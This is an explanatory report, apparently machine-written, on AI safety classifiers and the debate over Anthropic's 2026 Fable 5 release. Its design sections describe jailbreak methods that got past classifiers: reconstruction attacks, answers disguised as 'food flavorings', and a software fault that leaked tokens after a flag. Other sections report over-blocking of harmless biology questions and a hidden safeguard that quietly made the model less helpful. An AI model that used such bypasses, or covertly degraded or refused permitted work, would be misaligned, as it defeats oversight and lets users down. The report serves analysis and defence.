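# Can safety classifiers be safely deployed in front of real users? Wrong blocks, bypasses, privacy and proof

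## What safety classifiers do and where they sit

A safety classifier is an automated system that scores an AI model's input text, output text, or both for danger, and triggers an action when the score is high enough. It is separate from the model, which developers also train to refuse dangerous requests. Users keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get past a model's safeguards, and the classifier is there to catch what the training misses. The dangers in question are mainly help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and with cyberattacks.

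A narrow jailbreak gets answers to one or a few dangerous requests, while a universal jailbreak works on most dangerous requests in a domain. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described a system aimed at universal jailbreaks. They reasoned that a novice who wants to make a weapon needs many detailed answers, nearly all of them correct, and cannot check them. Anthropic's later filters descend from this system.

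The most detailed public case of such filters in front of ordinary users began on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic launched one model under two names. It released Claude Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). It released Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer of these classifiers, only to vetted partners, who at first were defenders of critical software.

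It is not quite clear how many fewer classifiers Mythos 5 has than Fable 5. Anthropic wrote in the launch post that safeguards were lifted "in some areas", but its notes for developers describe Mythos 5 as having none of Fable 5's classifiers.

### How a request travels through the system

Suppose somebody asks Fable 5 how a particular piece of malware spreads. Before the model writes anything, a classifier scores the prompt. If the score is low, the model starts to answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and most applications show the text as it arrives, which is called streaming. Scoring continues during streaming because an answer can start harmlessly and turn dangerous later, and a classifier that waited until the end would let the user read all of it. A flag can therefore come before the first word or in the middle of a sentence, and developers who follow Anthropic's *Refusals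 and fallback* discard any partial answer they have received.

The system has to stop an answer as soon as the classifier flags it. In trials by Sharma and colleagues, one tester appeared to have found a universal jailbreak, but the team then discovered that a fault in the surrounding software was letting through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

Classifiers may be late to flag agents (models that work through a task in many steps, using software tools). In the ExploitBench test, a model tries to turn known bugs in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average.

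A flag is the classifier's decision that a request or an answer has scored too high, whether or not that decision is right. The operator decides what happens next. The bluntest option is a refusal, which withholds the answer or cuts it off partway. Fable 5's apps instead use a fallback, sending the flagged request to a less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) and telling the user. The idea, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), is that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, so its answer should do little harm. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a block by default, with a code for the reason, and have to set up the fallback themselves. If they do, Anthropic may keep later turns of a flagged conversation on the weaker model for about an hour.

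Other actions happen out of the user's sight. The operator can log the exchange, which allows human review. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, which rules out zero data retention for these models, an agreement that the provider does not keep a customer's prompts and answers after processing them. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post that accompanied the paper of the same name, raised the possibility of watching for users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers and investigating them. An operator who concludes that a user means harm can close the account. Before any of this, an operator can run a shadow deployment, in which the classifier scores live traffic and records its decisions but does not act on them, so that engineers can count the flags before they affect users.

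### A block is not a refusal by the model

A model refuses by writing a reply such as "I can't help with that", which its training has made likely. A classifier is a separate system, and it can block a request that the model might have answered. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show the difference, since they are the same model but only one of them will do cybersecurity work. The two layers also differ in strength. Claude 3.5 Sonnet on its own refused 14% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, and adding the 2025 classifiers raised that figure above 95%.

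Users see much the same thing after a classifier's block as after a refusal by the model, and Anthropic's labels do not reliably distinguish the two. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes a block as labelled "refusal" in the technical part of the response, while a refusal by the model arrives as standard text without that label. In Anthropic's billing guide for Fable 5, both arrive under the "refusal" label, and a further field shows which classifier acted. A developer who counts these labels could easily confuse classifier blocks with the model's own refusals.

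Press accounts vary too. Axios wrote that Fable 5 reroutes risky queries, which is accurate for the apps. *Behold Mythos!*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described Fable 5 as a model that "doesn't respond" to prompts on security, biology or chemistry, which could lead readers to think that the model itself declines and that the user gets no answer.

An operator can fix a classifier that blocks too much by adjusting its settings, without changing the model. If the model itself refuses too much, its developer usually has to train it further.

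### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

A classifier's raw output is a score, such as a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely an exchange is to be harmful. The main setting is the threshold, the score above which the classifier acts. Every exchange then ends in one of four ways.

| | The classifier flags it | The classifier lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful exchange** | Correct flag | False negative: the harm gets past |
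| **Harmless exchange** | False positive: a wrong block | Correct pass |

Recall is the share of harmful exchanges that the classifier flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The ExploitBench result above amounts to a recall of 99%. That test can't measure precision because it included only attempts the classifier should stop.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful. In an invented example, a classifier screens a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, so the base rate is one in ten thousand. It catches 95 of the 100, a recall of 95%, and wrongly flags only one in a thousand harmless exchanges. With 999,900 harmless exchanges, that makes about 1,000 wrong flags. Only 95 of the roughly 1,095 flags are right, so precision is below 9%, even though both error rates looked excellent.

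In practice, no threshold perfectly separates harmful exchanges from harmless ones, because their scores overlap. A security consultant testing a client's network and a criminal attacking it may type the same words, and a classifier given only those words must score both the same. A lower threshold stops more criminals but also more consultants, while a higher one lets more of both through. To reduce both errors at once, the operator needs a better classifier or more information about who is asking.

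Operators who worry more about missed attacks than wrong blocks will deliberately set a low threshold. This creates a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the operator blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic said it had tuned Fable 5 this way, with fallbacks in under 5% of sessions by its own early count. The margin also depends on which topics the operator chooses to restrict. Anthropic chose to send most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, so a student's harmless question about cell biology could trigger a fallback even if the classifier worked exactly as designed. Such a fallback is still a false positive under the definition used here.

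The trade-off also makes classifiers harder to compare, since one that flags nearly everything will look robust. Researchers therefore hold one error rate constant and measure the other. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of most of their classifiers so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and then compared how well the classifiers resisted attacks.

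### Four designs and what they cost

The 2025 system used two classifiers, one for the prompt and one for the answer. To train them, Sharma and colleagues wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted content (such as explaining high-school chemistry) and restricted content (such as purifying restricted chemicals). A language model without safety training then produced prompts and answers for every item on the list. The team varied these by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and added harmless queries to limit false positives.

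The input classifier is a language model fine-tuned to judge the whole prompt. It also learned to block prompts meant to set up a code with the model. The output classifier's task is harder because it must judge an answer before it is complete. At each token, it uses the text so far to estimate the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the stream as soon as the estimate passes the threshold. Running the model with both classifiers took 23.7% more computation than running it alone.

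Its weakness was that the output classifier never saw the question. Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, found two families of attack that used this separation. In a reconstruction attack the user scatters a harmful question in harmless-looking fragments, for example across the functions of a computer program, and has the model put it together. In an obfuscation attack the user has the model disguise its answer, so that chemical reagents become "food flavorings". A passage about food flavorings looks innocent to a classifier that does not know what was agreed beforehand. (Such tricks cost the attacker something. Under two attacks of this sort Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%.)

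An exchange classifier closes that gap by scoring the answer together with the question. It first checks the prompt alone, then scores each new batch of tokens in the context of the whole conversation as the model writes. Testers found serious vulnerabilities in it at less than half the rate per query that they did in the older pair. But scoring the answer now required a larger classifier, and the filter used about 50% more compute than the pair.

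The next step was a cascade. A small classifier, about a third of the size of the large one, screens every exchange and passes on only those that look suspicious, around 10% of traffic. The large classifier makes the decision on these. Because a flag from the small classifier leads to a closer look and not to a refusal, engineers can make it very sensitive without annoying users. The cascade and a newer version of the large classifier together reduced computation by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier, with the newer version alone accounting for a threefold saving. If the small classifier misses something, the large one never scores it, so Cunningham and colleagues set the small classifier's threshold to catch the vast majority of the attacks in their collection, which is reassuring about attacks that resemble those.

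The last design hardly needs a separate classifier for most traffic. While a language model produces a token, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, which the model normally uses once and discards. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

p(harmful) = σ(W·ψ + b)

ψ stands for the activations, W for the weights, b for a constant, and σ for a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier.

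A streaming probe has to score every token, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. If two conversations open with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful, a naive training rule would push the probe's score for that paragraph toward 50%. The team changed the rule to give the most weight to the tokens with the highest danger scores. The probe can then rate the opening as harmless without penalty, but it is penalized heavily for a confident alarm in a harmless conversation. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens in training so that one odd word does not trigger a flag.

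The resulting probe nearly matched a much larger external classifier on recorded jailbreaks, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. In the final system, the probe scores all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the external classifier. The system then decides those cases using a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the external classifier's score (45%). In a month of shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, it used about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier and 8 times less than the cascade without probes.

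If the computation used by the older pair of input and output classifiers is set at 100, the exchange classifier uses 150, the cascade 27.8 and the probe system 3.5. These figures may not be comparable with the 23.7% reported in 2025, because that number appears to come from a different build of the older pair. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* directly estimates that the probe system adds roughly 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4's traffic. All these figures are the developer's own measurements. If they are even approximately right, the extra computation is no longer much of a reason to leave a model unguarded, at least for a company that runs the model itself. A firm that rents access to someone else's model cannot read its activations and has to use external classifiers.

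Fable 5's cybersecurity filter follows the last design. A probe checks all traffic, then a separate language model makes its own assessment, and the filter combines the two results. Anthropic weighted the filter's training data towards long agent tasks, where it expects widespread abuse. What the filter blocks can change between releases. Anthropic designed the version on the successor model, Fable 5.1, to block the same risky exchanges but permit some searching for vulnerabilities, which is routine work for people who defend software.

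### Filters at other companies

According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses two tiers. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation touches on a sensitive topic such as biology. If it does, a second classifier that uses more compute examines the conversation. Anthropic's first check looks for signs of a jailbreak attempt rather than for a topic.

*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists filters that other developers can put around a model of their choice. They include Meta's Llama Guard, which screens both prompts and answers, Google's ShieldGemma, which comes in several sizes, and OpenAI's Moderation service. Most of these filters need the same specialised chips (GPUs) as the models they guard. The researchers, from BITS Pilani in India and the London firm Trustwise, asked how far one could get without GPUs and built a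 three-stage cascade to screen prompts. The first stage checks for fixed text patterns. The second is a simple statistical classifier that runs on an ordinary processor and mostly counts words and letter sequences. The third is a small neural network that runs on a GPU.

When attacks came from the same sources as its training data, the simple classifier handled 80% of prompts by itself with close to the best accuracy. But it rated 72% of attacks from new sources as harmless with high confidence. This is the most damaging kind of error in a cascade, because those attacks never reached the neural network. On a 0-to-1 measure that combines precision and recall, the full pipeline scored only 0.573 on attacks from new sources, up from 0.435 for the simple classifier.

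## Three answers to whether they are safe to deploy

A model with a safety filter is safer than the same model without one, but riskier than the same model kept in the laboratory. The 2026 dispute over Fable 5 produced three answers to whether such a model should be released. Some would release it now and fix the filter's mistakes as people use it. Others would release it only if the filter meets conditions that protect users. A third group would keep the dangerous capability from the general public however good the filter is.

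Anthropic argued at length for releasing now. The other two positions come from many authors, who started from different worries, and few of them would accept every premise.

### Release now and repair errors in use

On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over a reported bypass, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The company defended its release that day in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and again when the models returned, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Put together, the argument runs like this:

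1. No developer can at present make a model immune to jailbreaks.
2. Several layers of defence can make jailbreaks narrow or expensive, which brings the risk of a very capable model down to about that of models already in use.
3. Withholding the model would deny users all its other capabilities, in work that has nothing to do with weapons or hacking.
4. The developer can reduce wrong blocks after launch.
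5. The remaining risk, and a period of frustrating wrong blocks, are a fair price for wide access.

The developer should therefore release the model now, with the classifier as one of several layers and a wide safety margin, and correct errors during use.

Premises 1 to 4 are claims of fact, though the fourth is really a forecast. The fifth is a judgement of value.

Few people dispute that safeguards are imperfect. Anthropic conceded that narrow jailbreaks work on every safeguard in the industry and that somebody will probably find a universal one eventually. Security expert Bruce Schneier, who thought the company's earlier claims about the Mythos models were self-serving, agreed in *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (2026) that there is "no foolproof way" to stop people using AI for harm. But people who want to hold such models back start from the same fact, so it doesn't settle whether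 to release them.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the second premise. The safety margin is meant to absorb minor jailbreaks, since a user who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only the requests inside the margin and still cannot have the model build a chain of software exploits. The model's training to refuse is a second layer, and monitoring is a third, meant to catch the few attackers who get further before they can do much harm. Anthropic gave this monitoring as its reason for storing conversations.

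Anthropic claims that Fable 5's risk is comparable to that of models other companies already sell, not that it is low. As evidence, it says that its own staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms spent thousands of hours testing before launch and found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic wanted the model back on sale, and it is the source for both this result and the report that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found the safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

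The record on fixing safeguards after launch is mixed. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, that the company knew it would block some harmless requests at first and was already working on the problem. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" and hoped tuning would fix them.

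*Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, an article in Understanding AI, reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after launch triggered a downgrade to a weaker model, but that the same question got a normal answer by the time the article appeared. Anthropic later reported in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that its updated biology classifier stops many fewer harmless requests than the launch version.

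In cybersecurity, by contrast, Anthropic admitted that a repair increased wrong blocks. The new classifier, trained to close the bypass behind the June order, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging. Wrong blocks may therefore not decline steadily as classifiers are repaired in use. Every new bypass is a reason to widen the margin again, and users may see the filter loosen in one field while it tightens in another.

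The remaining question is a value judgement. Anthropic said it accepted more false positives so that more people could use the model's other capabilities. A subscriber who wants help with a spreadsheet will probably agree with that choice, but a hospital that fears a ransomware attack may not. The people who benefit from wide access are not always the ones an attack would hurt, and the company weighing their interests also sells the model. Anthropic does not claim that developers alone should make this choice. In its June statement, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

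### Release only with a filter that is narrow, visible and open to appeal

Several people who criticized Fable 5's safeguards in June did not object to filtering itself. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, wrote in his Interconnects post *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that the cybersecurity and biology filters seemed oversensitive but that Anthropic was "definitely within its power" to impose them. He objected to another safeguard, which made Fable 5 less helpful with building frontier language models without telling the user. He called a model that does this "categorically misaligned" and asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier there too.

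The case for setting conditions, drawn from Lambert, other critics and business customers, goes roughly as follows:

1. A broad filter stops legitimate work, including research that could help people.
2. A user who does not know that a filter has acted cannot allow for it, work around it or contest it.
3. Some customers have duties to clients and regulators that they cannot meet if the AI provider keeps their conversations and its staff may read them.
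4. A provider may limit what its product does, but it owes users honesty about the limits, a remedy for mistakes, and no more intrusion than the danger requires.

A developer should put a classifier in front of users only if it is narrow and visible, users can appeal its decisions, and it uses little of their data.

Here too the last premise is the value judgement, and the others are factual. The second is close to a truism. How much weight the first deserves depends on how much legitimate work the filter stops, which has to be measured.

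The critics wanted different remedies. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy whom Goldman quoted, said that "secret sabotage" strengthened the suspicion that AI companies use safety as cover for monopoly. Making the restrictions visible to users would answer at least part of that objection. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that the restrictions would hamper people who apply AI to cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Visible restrictions would hamper them just as much. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would go on using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. No improvement to the filter would answer that objection, because it is about power.

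Anthropic conceded the point about visibility within about a day. The developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) welcomed the change but thought it would be much better to drop that category of refusals. People who ask for a narrow filter may therefore want either fewer forbidden topics or a more accurate classifier. Neyshabur and Willison wanted fewer forbidden topics, which is a matter of policy. A biologist whose question about protein triggers a fallback might be content with the same topics if the classifier were more accurate.

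An appeal helps only users who know they were blocked. In *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic's developer account, ClaudeDevs, listed the existing routes: a feedback command in its coding tool, a thumbs-down button in the apps, and an appeal form for developers who connect their own software. It said the reports help tune the classifiers. A prompt decision on the blocked request would be much more useful to a user with a deadline.

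Business customers, by contrast, objected to how their data was stored. Microsoft reportedly restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 while its legal and compliance teams reviewed how Anthropic handles data (TechRadar, *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*). Anthropic then consulted more than 100 customers and described their difficulties in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. A firm that lets another company hold its data may have to notify all its own customers and amend their contracts. Strict rules also govern who may read privileged legal papers or drug-safety reports, so many regulated firms wanted their own staff to do any human review of flags.

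This is Anthropic's summary of what its customers think, published to announce a product that meets their objections by keeping the data in the customer's own cloud storage. But Anthropic was under real pressure. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, predicted on an earnings call that Anthropic would change course because "they'll see it in the revenue". Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* quoted him and noted that OpenAI and other rivals had kept zero data retention. Customers who can switch to a rival can enforce a condition that a lone researcher can only request.

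This position's conditions conflict with each other. ClaudeDevs said that people find it easier to work around a safeguard they can see, so Anthropic has to make it more robust, which for now means more false positives. The reasoning is plausible, since an attacker who sees a block knows that the attempt failed and that another wording is worth trying. If it is right, users who ask for a visible filter will get a broader one, at least for a while. Storage creates a similar conflict. Anthropic's launch post listed reducing false positives as one use for the stored conversations, so a provider that keeps less data may take longer to find its wrong blocks.

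The case for conditions still stands, but the people who make it have to say which condition they would give up first. Lambert's answer is fairly clear, because he could accept an oversensitive filter but not a hidden one. A bank would presumably give priority to keeping custody of its data.

### Keep the dangerous capability for vetted users

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) starts from the problem of the consultant and the criminal who type the same words. Most requests fall in a grey zone of this kind, it argues, where the same answer is harmful or harmless depending on who wants it and why. Others reach a similar conclusion from the weakness of filters or the needs of defenders. Their combined case is this:

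1. Whether an answer does harm often depends on who is asking, and a safety system that reads only the conversation has no trustworthy information about that.
2. Determined attackers get past filters, so a filtered model in public hands can still carry the danger of the unfiltered one.
3. Developers can vet people, and so give the capability to those who defend systems or do legitimate research.
4. Restriction delays attackers for long enough that defenders benefit first.
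5. Where misuse could be catastrophic, keeping the capability from attackers matters more than giving it to everybody at once.

A developer should therefore restrict such a capability to vetted users or hold it back, rather than rely on a classifier to make it safe for general release.

Once again only the last premise is a judgement of value. The fourth is the factual claim that opponents attack most.

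The fullest plan for restricted access is *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), by Shaun Ee and five co-authors, which deals only with cybersecurity. It proposes that developers grade access by risk. They would promote weaker capabilities widely, manage access to stronger ones through identity checks and monitoring, and apply "Deny by Default" to the strongest, such as those that would give the user the offensive power of a state. Only a few thoroughly vetted defenders would get access to these, and in the extreme case only the developer and governments. Other organisations could still benefit without access to the model. In one proposed scheme, the operator of a very capable system keeps it under tight control and runs simulated attacks on their behalf to show them where they are weak.

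Ee and his co-authors discuss technical controls as a way to lower a model's capability, which leaves room for general release of a model filtered by classifiers. They complain that developers look at how criminals might use a capability but seldom ask whether important defenders could safely have it.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* proposes something closer to a replacement for guessing at intent. Its system refuses grey-zone requests by default and opens categories of knowledge to users who pass the right check. In its biology example, basic knowledge is open to all, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require proof of identity, and questions about viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. An attacker who splits a dangerous question into innocent-looking pieces gains little, because the pieces also require a credential, which clever prompting does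 not supply.

The system still has to recognise that a question is about virology. The proposal does this by detecting which specialised part of the model becomes active, and it then checks the user's permissions. Recognising a topic is easier than judging intent, but it is still classification and can still go wrong. Certified virologists would get answers that a cautious filter would refuse them, while a curious amateur with no certificate would be refused every time.

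The argument that weak filters make deployment unsafe has mostly been conditional. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* pointed out that Anthropic itself had considered Fable 5 without its safeguards too great a cyber risk to release publicly. If people can easily jailbreak those safeguards, the model might pose risks on a scale that would prompt government intervention in other technologies. At the end of June, however, Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak. In Enterprise Security Tech, security professionals saw a potential weakness in how Anthropic routes risky questions to a weaker model. One of them, Alfredo Hickman of Kai, noted that this routing appeared to be Anthropic's primary protection.

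Several decisions fit the case for restriction, although the people who made them may not have accepted all of it. Anthropic gave its first Mythos model only to selected organisations in April 2026. The June order removed Fable 5 from general use. According to Anthropic, though, the government's letter did not specify the security concern, so the order is poor evidence of what officials think about classifiers in general. *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, from the think tank IAPS, describes OpenAI's vetted-access programme, which is open to approved companies and independent security professionals.

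Opponents reply that restriction shuts out defenders. Joshua Saxe argued in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* that reliable defensive tools will come from opening frontier models to "as wide and as diverse a constituency of defenders as possible", including junior engineers, hobbyists and graduate students. Jaya Baloo, head of security at the firm Aisle, warned in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* that limits on access can widen the gap between rich organisations and everyone else. Even supporters of vetting see problems with the present schemes. IAPS observed that the launch partners in Anthropic's programme included 12 large technology firms, that OpenAI's programme was more open, and that federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure seemed less involved in either. It concluded that government should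 help run such access, not that developers should abandon it.

Restricting access to a model may also delay attackers only briefly. Schneier estimated that other leading developers were no more than a few months behind Fable 5 and open models less than a year behind. He also reported that a company in Prague had used a much smaller model and better surrounding software to match the few Anthropic cyber results that anyone could verify. *Asymmetry by Design* partly concedes the point, since attackers can use open models, steal advanced ones or build their own. If defenders have nothing comparable, the result is an "offensive overhang", in which organisations grow steadily more exposed. The R Street Institute's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster, not new* applied this argument to banks, hospitals and utilities, which stay vulnerable while they wait for the best tools.

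An essay in Lawfare compared such a delay to China's zero-Covid policy, which kept the virus out for two years but ended in a wave of deaths because too few elderly people were vaccinated and the vaccines were less potent. On that view, restriction helps only if somebody uses the time to strengthen defences, and adjusting a classifier or a vetting scheme won't make that happen.

A developer can also combine release and restriction, as Anthropic does with one model. It held Mythos back in April, said it hoped to release such models once its safeguards were strong enough, and decided in June that they were. A supporter of restriction has to show that this judgement was premature, or that no filter could ever justify release.

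### Where the three answers part

Eight questions divide the three positions, and most of them are at least partly factual.

1. **How often does the filter stop harmless requests?** Anthropic's case can survive a bad start if the number falls. Critics who want a narrow filter need to know what it is now.
2. **Which users bear the errors?** If wrong blocks fall mostly on security staff and biologists, a general release withholds the model's help from many of the people whom a vetting scheme would admit first.
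3. **What should users learn when a filter acts?** Lambert treats notice as a basic duty, while Anthropic at first gave it up for a narrower filter and a faster launch.
4. **Does a bypass show that the filter has failed?** For Anthropic the answer depends on what the bypass unlocks. Someone who thinks that no classifier should stand between the public and a dangerous capability will see even a narrow bypass as a warning.
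5. **Can people turn the filter against users, and can it break down?** An extra layer makes a model safer only if attackers cannot exploit the layer itself and ordinary faults do not disable it.
6. **Must the provider store conversations to catch misuse?** Anthropic counts monitoring over time among its layers of defence. Its regulated customers wanted the protection without giving up custody of their data.
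7. **When should a flag lead to human review, or to the police?** A wrong block costs a user some time and patience, but a wrong report could cost far more.
8. **How can an operator tell whether the filter works?** The claim that Fable 5 is about as risky as its competitors, and the opposing claim that a filtered model may be as dangerous as an unfiltered one, both depend on tests that few people outside the company can run.

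## How often harmless requests are blocked

Anthropic has published three rates for its classifiers that look comparable but count different things.

| Rate | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | Refusals that the first Constitutional Classifiers added in 2025 | Requests in ordinary traffic |
| 0.05% | Flags by the later probe system in its shadow deployment | Requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025 |
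| Under 5% | Sessions with at least one fallback | Sessions on Fable 5 around its launch |

None of these three figures is a false positive rate, because each includes correct flags, though some press reports called the last one that. Anthropic wrote that the safeguards "trigger" in under 5% of sessions on average, which covers people trying to build malware as well as students asking about cells. If attackers are rare, the trigger rate may be close to the false positive rate. But Fable 5 also screens for distillation, and according to *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's September 2026 launch post for the next version, distillers often work through thousands of fake accounts. Correct flags could therefore make up a fair part of the 5%.

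The first two rates also come from a much narrower filter, which checked only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Fable 5's classifiers covered hacking and most of biology and chemistry as well. The jump from 0.05% to 5% therefore doesn't mean that classifiers became a hundred times worse within six months.

### How much the newer design improved

Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, a fall of 87%. The gain is smaller in their own results table, where a version of the older pair of classifiers that they built for comparison refused 0.073% of production traffic. The final system refused 0.050%, about a third less. That is more than either of two intermediate designs, the exchange classifier (0.038%) and the first cascade (0.036%).

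More than nine tenths of the fall from 0.38% therefore appears in the older design, without any of the new ideas. The threshold may explain much of the fall. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated the older pair on WildChat, and the team in 2025 may have chosen a more cautious setting. The underlying models and the traffic may have changed too.

The refusal rate alone undersells the new system, though. Testers found serious vulnerabilities in it at a rate of 0.005 per thousand attempts, against 0.019 for the older pair, so it resisted attacks better while refusing slightly less. (The lower figure rests on a single vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, so the exact ratio means little.)

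### What small rates add up to

Suppose that a classifier screens 10 million exchanges and that 1 in 100,000 of them is harmful. It catches 95% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.05% of the harmless ones. With recall r, base rate b and false positive rate f, the precision is

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

The classifier catches 95 of the 100 harmful exchanges. It also wrongly flags about 5,000 harmless ones, so its precision is 95 out of 5,095, or about 2%. With a false positive rate of 0.38%, wrong flags rise to about 38,000 and precision drops to about 0.25%.

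The base rate in this example is an assumption. If 1 exchange in 10,000 were harmful, precision at the lower false positive rate would be about 16%. With ten times as many wrong flags, precision would be only about 2%, even if the classifier caught every harmful exchange.

An operator can reasonably accept such low precision if a wrong flag does little harm and a missed attack does a great deal. At 0.05%, the classifier stops about 53 harmless exchanges for every harmful one, and at 0.38% it stops 400. Sending 53 students to a weaker model seems justified if it stops one person who is really building a weapon, but much less so if most of the "harmful" exchanges are idle questions that would have come to nothing.

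Even a low rate of wrong flags per request can also add up for a regular user. If each request independently has probability p of being wrongly flagged, the chance of at least one wrong flag in a session of n requests is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A coding agent can easily make 100 requests during one task. Over 100 requests, the chance is about 4.9% if p is 0.05% and about 32% if p is 0.38%.

The 4.9% is close to Fable 5's "under 5% of sessions", but Fable 5 may not flag 0.05% of requests, because the per-request rate depends on how many requests a session contains. If its sessions averaged ten requests, a 5% session rate would correspond to about 0.5% per request.

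Real requests aren't independent either. Someone who asks one question about enzymes will probably ask another, so flags cluster. Fewer sessions contain a flag than the formula predicts, but those that do may contain many. With an average of 5%, an accountant could never see a fallback while a biologist sees one in nearly every conversation.

### Why Fable 5 launched with almost all biology blocked

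Before Fable 5, Anthropic's classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic wrote in the launch post that it went further because it worried that well-resourced attackers would seek help with very risky research, and because its models had become better at real laboratory problems. In one test, its Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of an adeno-associated virus's outer shell, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. This simple virus can deliver gene therapies, but the same skill might help somebody design a dangerous virus.

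Anthropic did not block only the dangerous part of biology because that part is hard to recognise. The company gave examples in its August post on the biology safeguards. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Those who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A capable attacker can present a weapons project as work of this kind, and the company cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

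The safety margin adds to this. Anthropic places biology requests on a line from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, with dual-use requests (those that could serve either purpose) next to the harmful end. The classifier is meant to block both dual-use and clearly harmful requests. The margin covers the requests just on the harmless side of these, and at launch it was so wide that it included almost everything a biology student might ask.

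Anthropic said the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. That estimate looks about right, since the refined classifier arrived about two months after launch. Complaints from users may have sped up the work, so refining the classifier before release might have taken longer. Biologists got little out of the early release but could still use the older models.

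Anthropic defines a false positive more narrowly than this report does. It counts a flag as false only when the request falls outside the topics it means to restrict. That includes wrong blocks inside the safety margin, but not a block on a vaccine researcher's honest question about a virus, because virology is a restricted topic. Anthropic's false positive rate could therefore be zero even if its classifiers blocked every harmless question about virology.

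### How broad the launch filter was in practice

The best outside evidence is a small anonymous test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, which was online by 11 June. The testers took 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a public collection of exam questions, and gave each one to Fable 5 in a separate run of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. They asked only for the letter of the right answer. As a control, they gave the same questions to Opus 4.8, which answered all 120.

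| Subject | Questions blocked on Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and another about how long muscles take to restore their energy supply after hard exercise.

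The overall block rate of 36% is a poor guide to ordinary use, because the testers deliberately took half of their questions from the life sciences and chemistry. The rates by subject are more informative, even with so few questions. All 15 biology questions were blocked. If they are typical of their kind, that result would be unlikely unless the true rate were above about 80%. None of the 45 questions in unrelated subjects was blocked, which suggests a rate below about 6% there, but that could still mean many wrong blocks.

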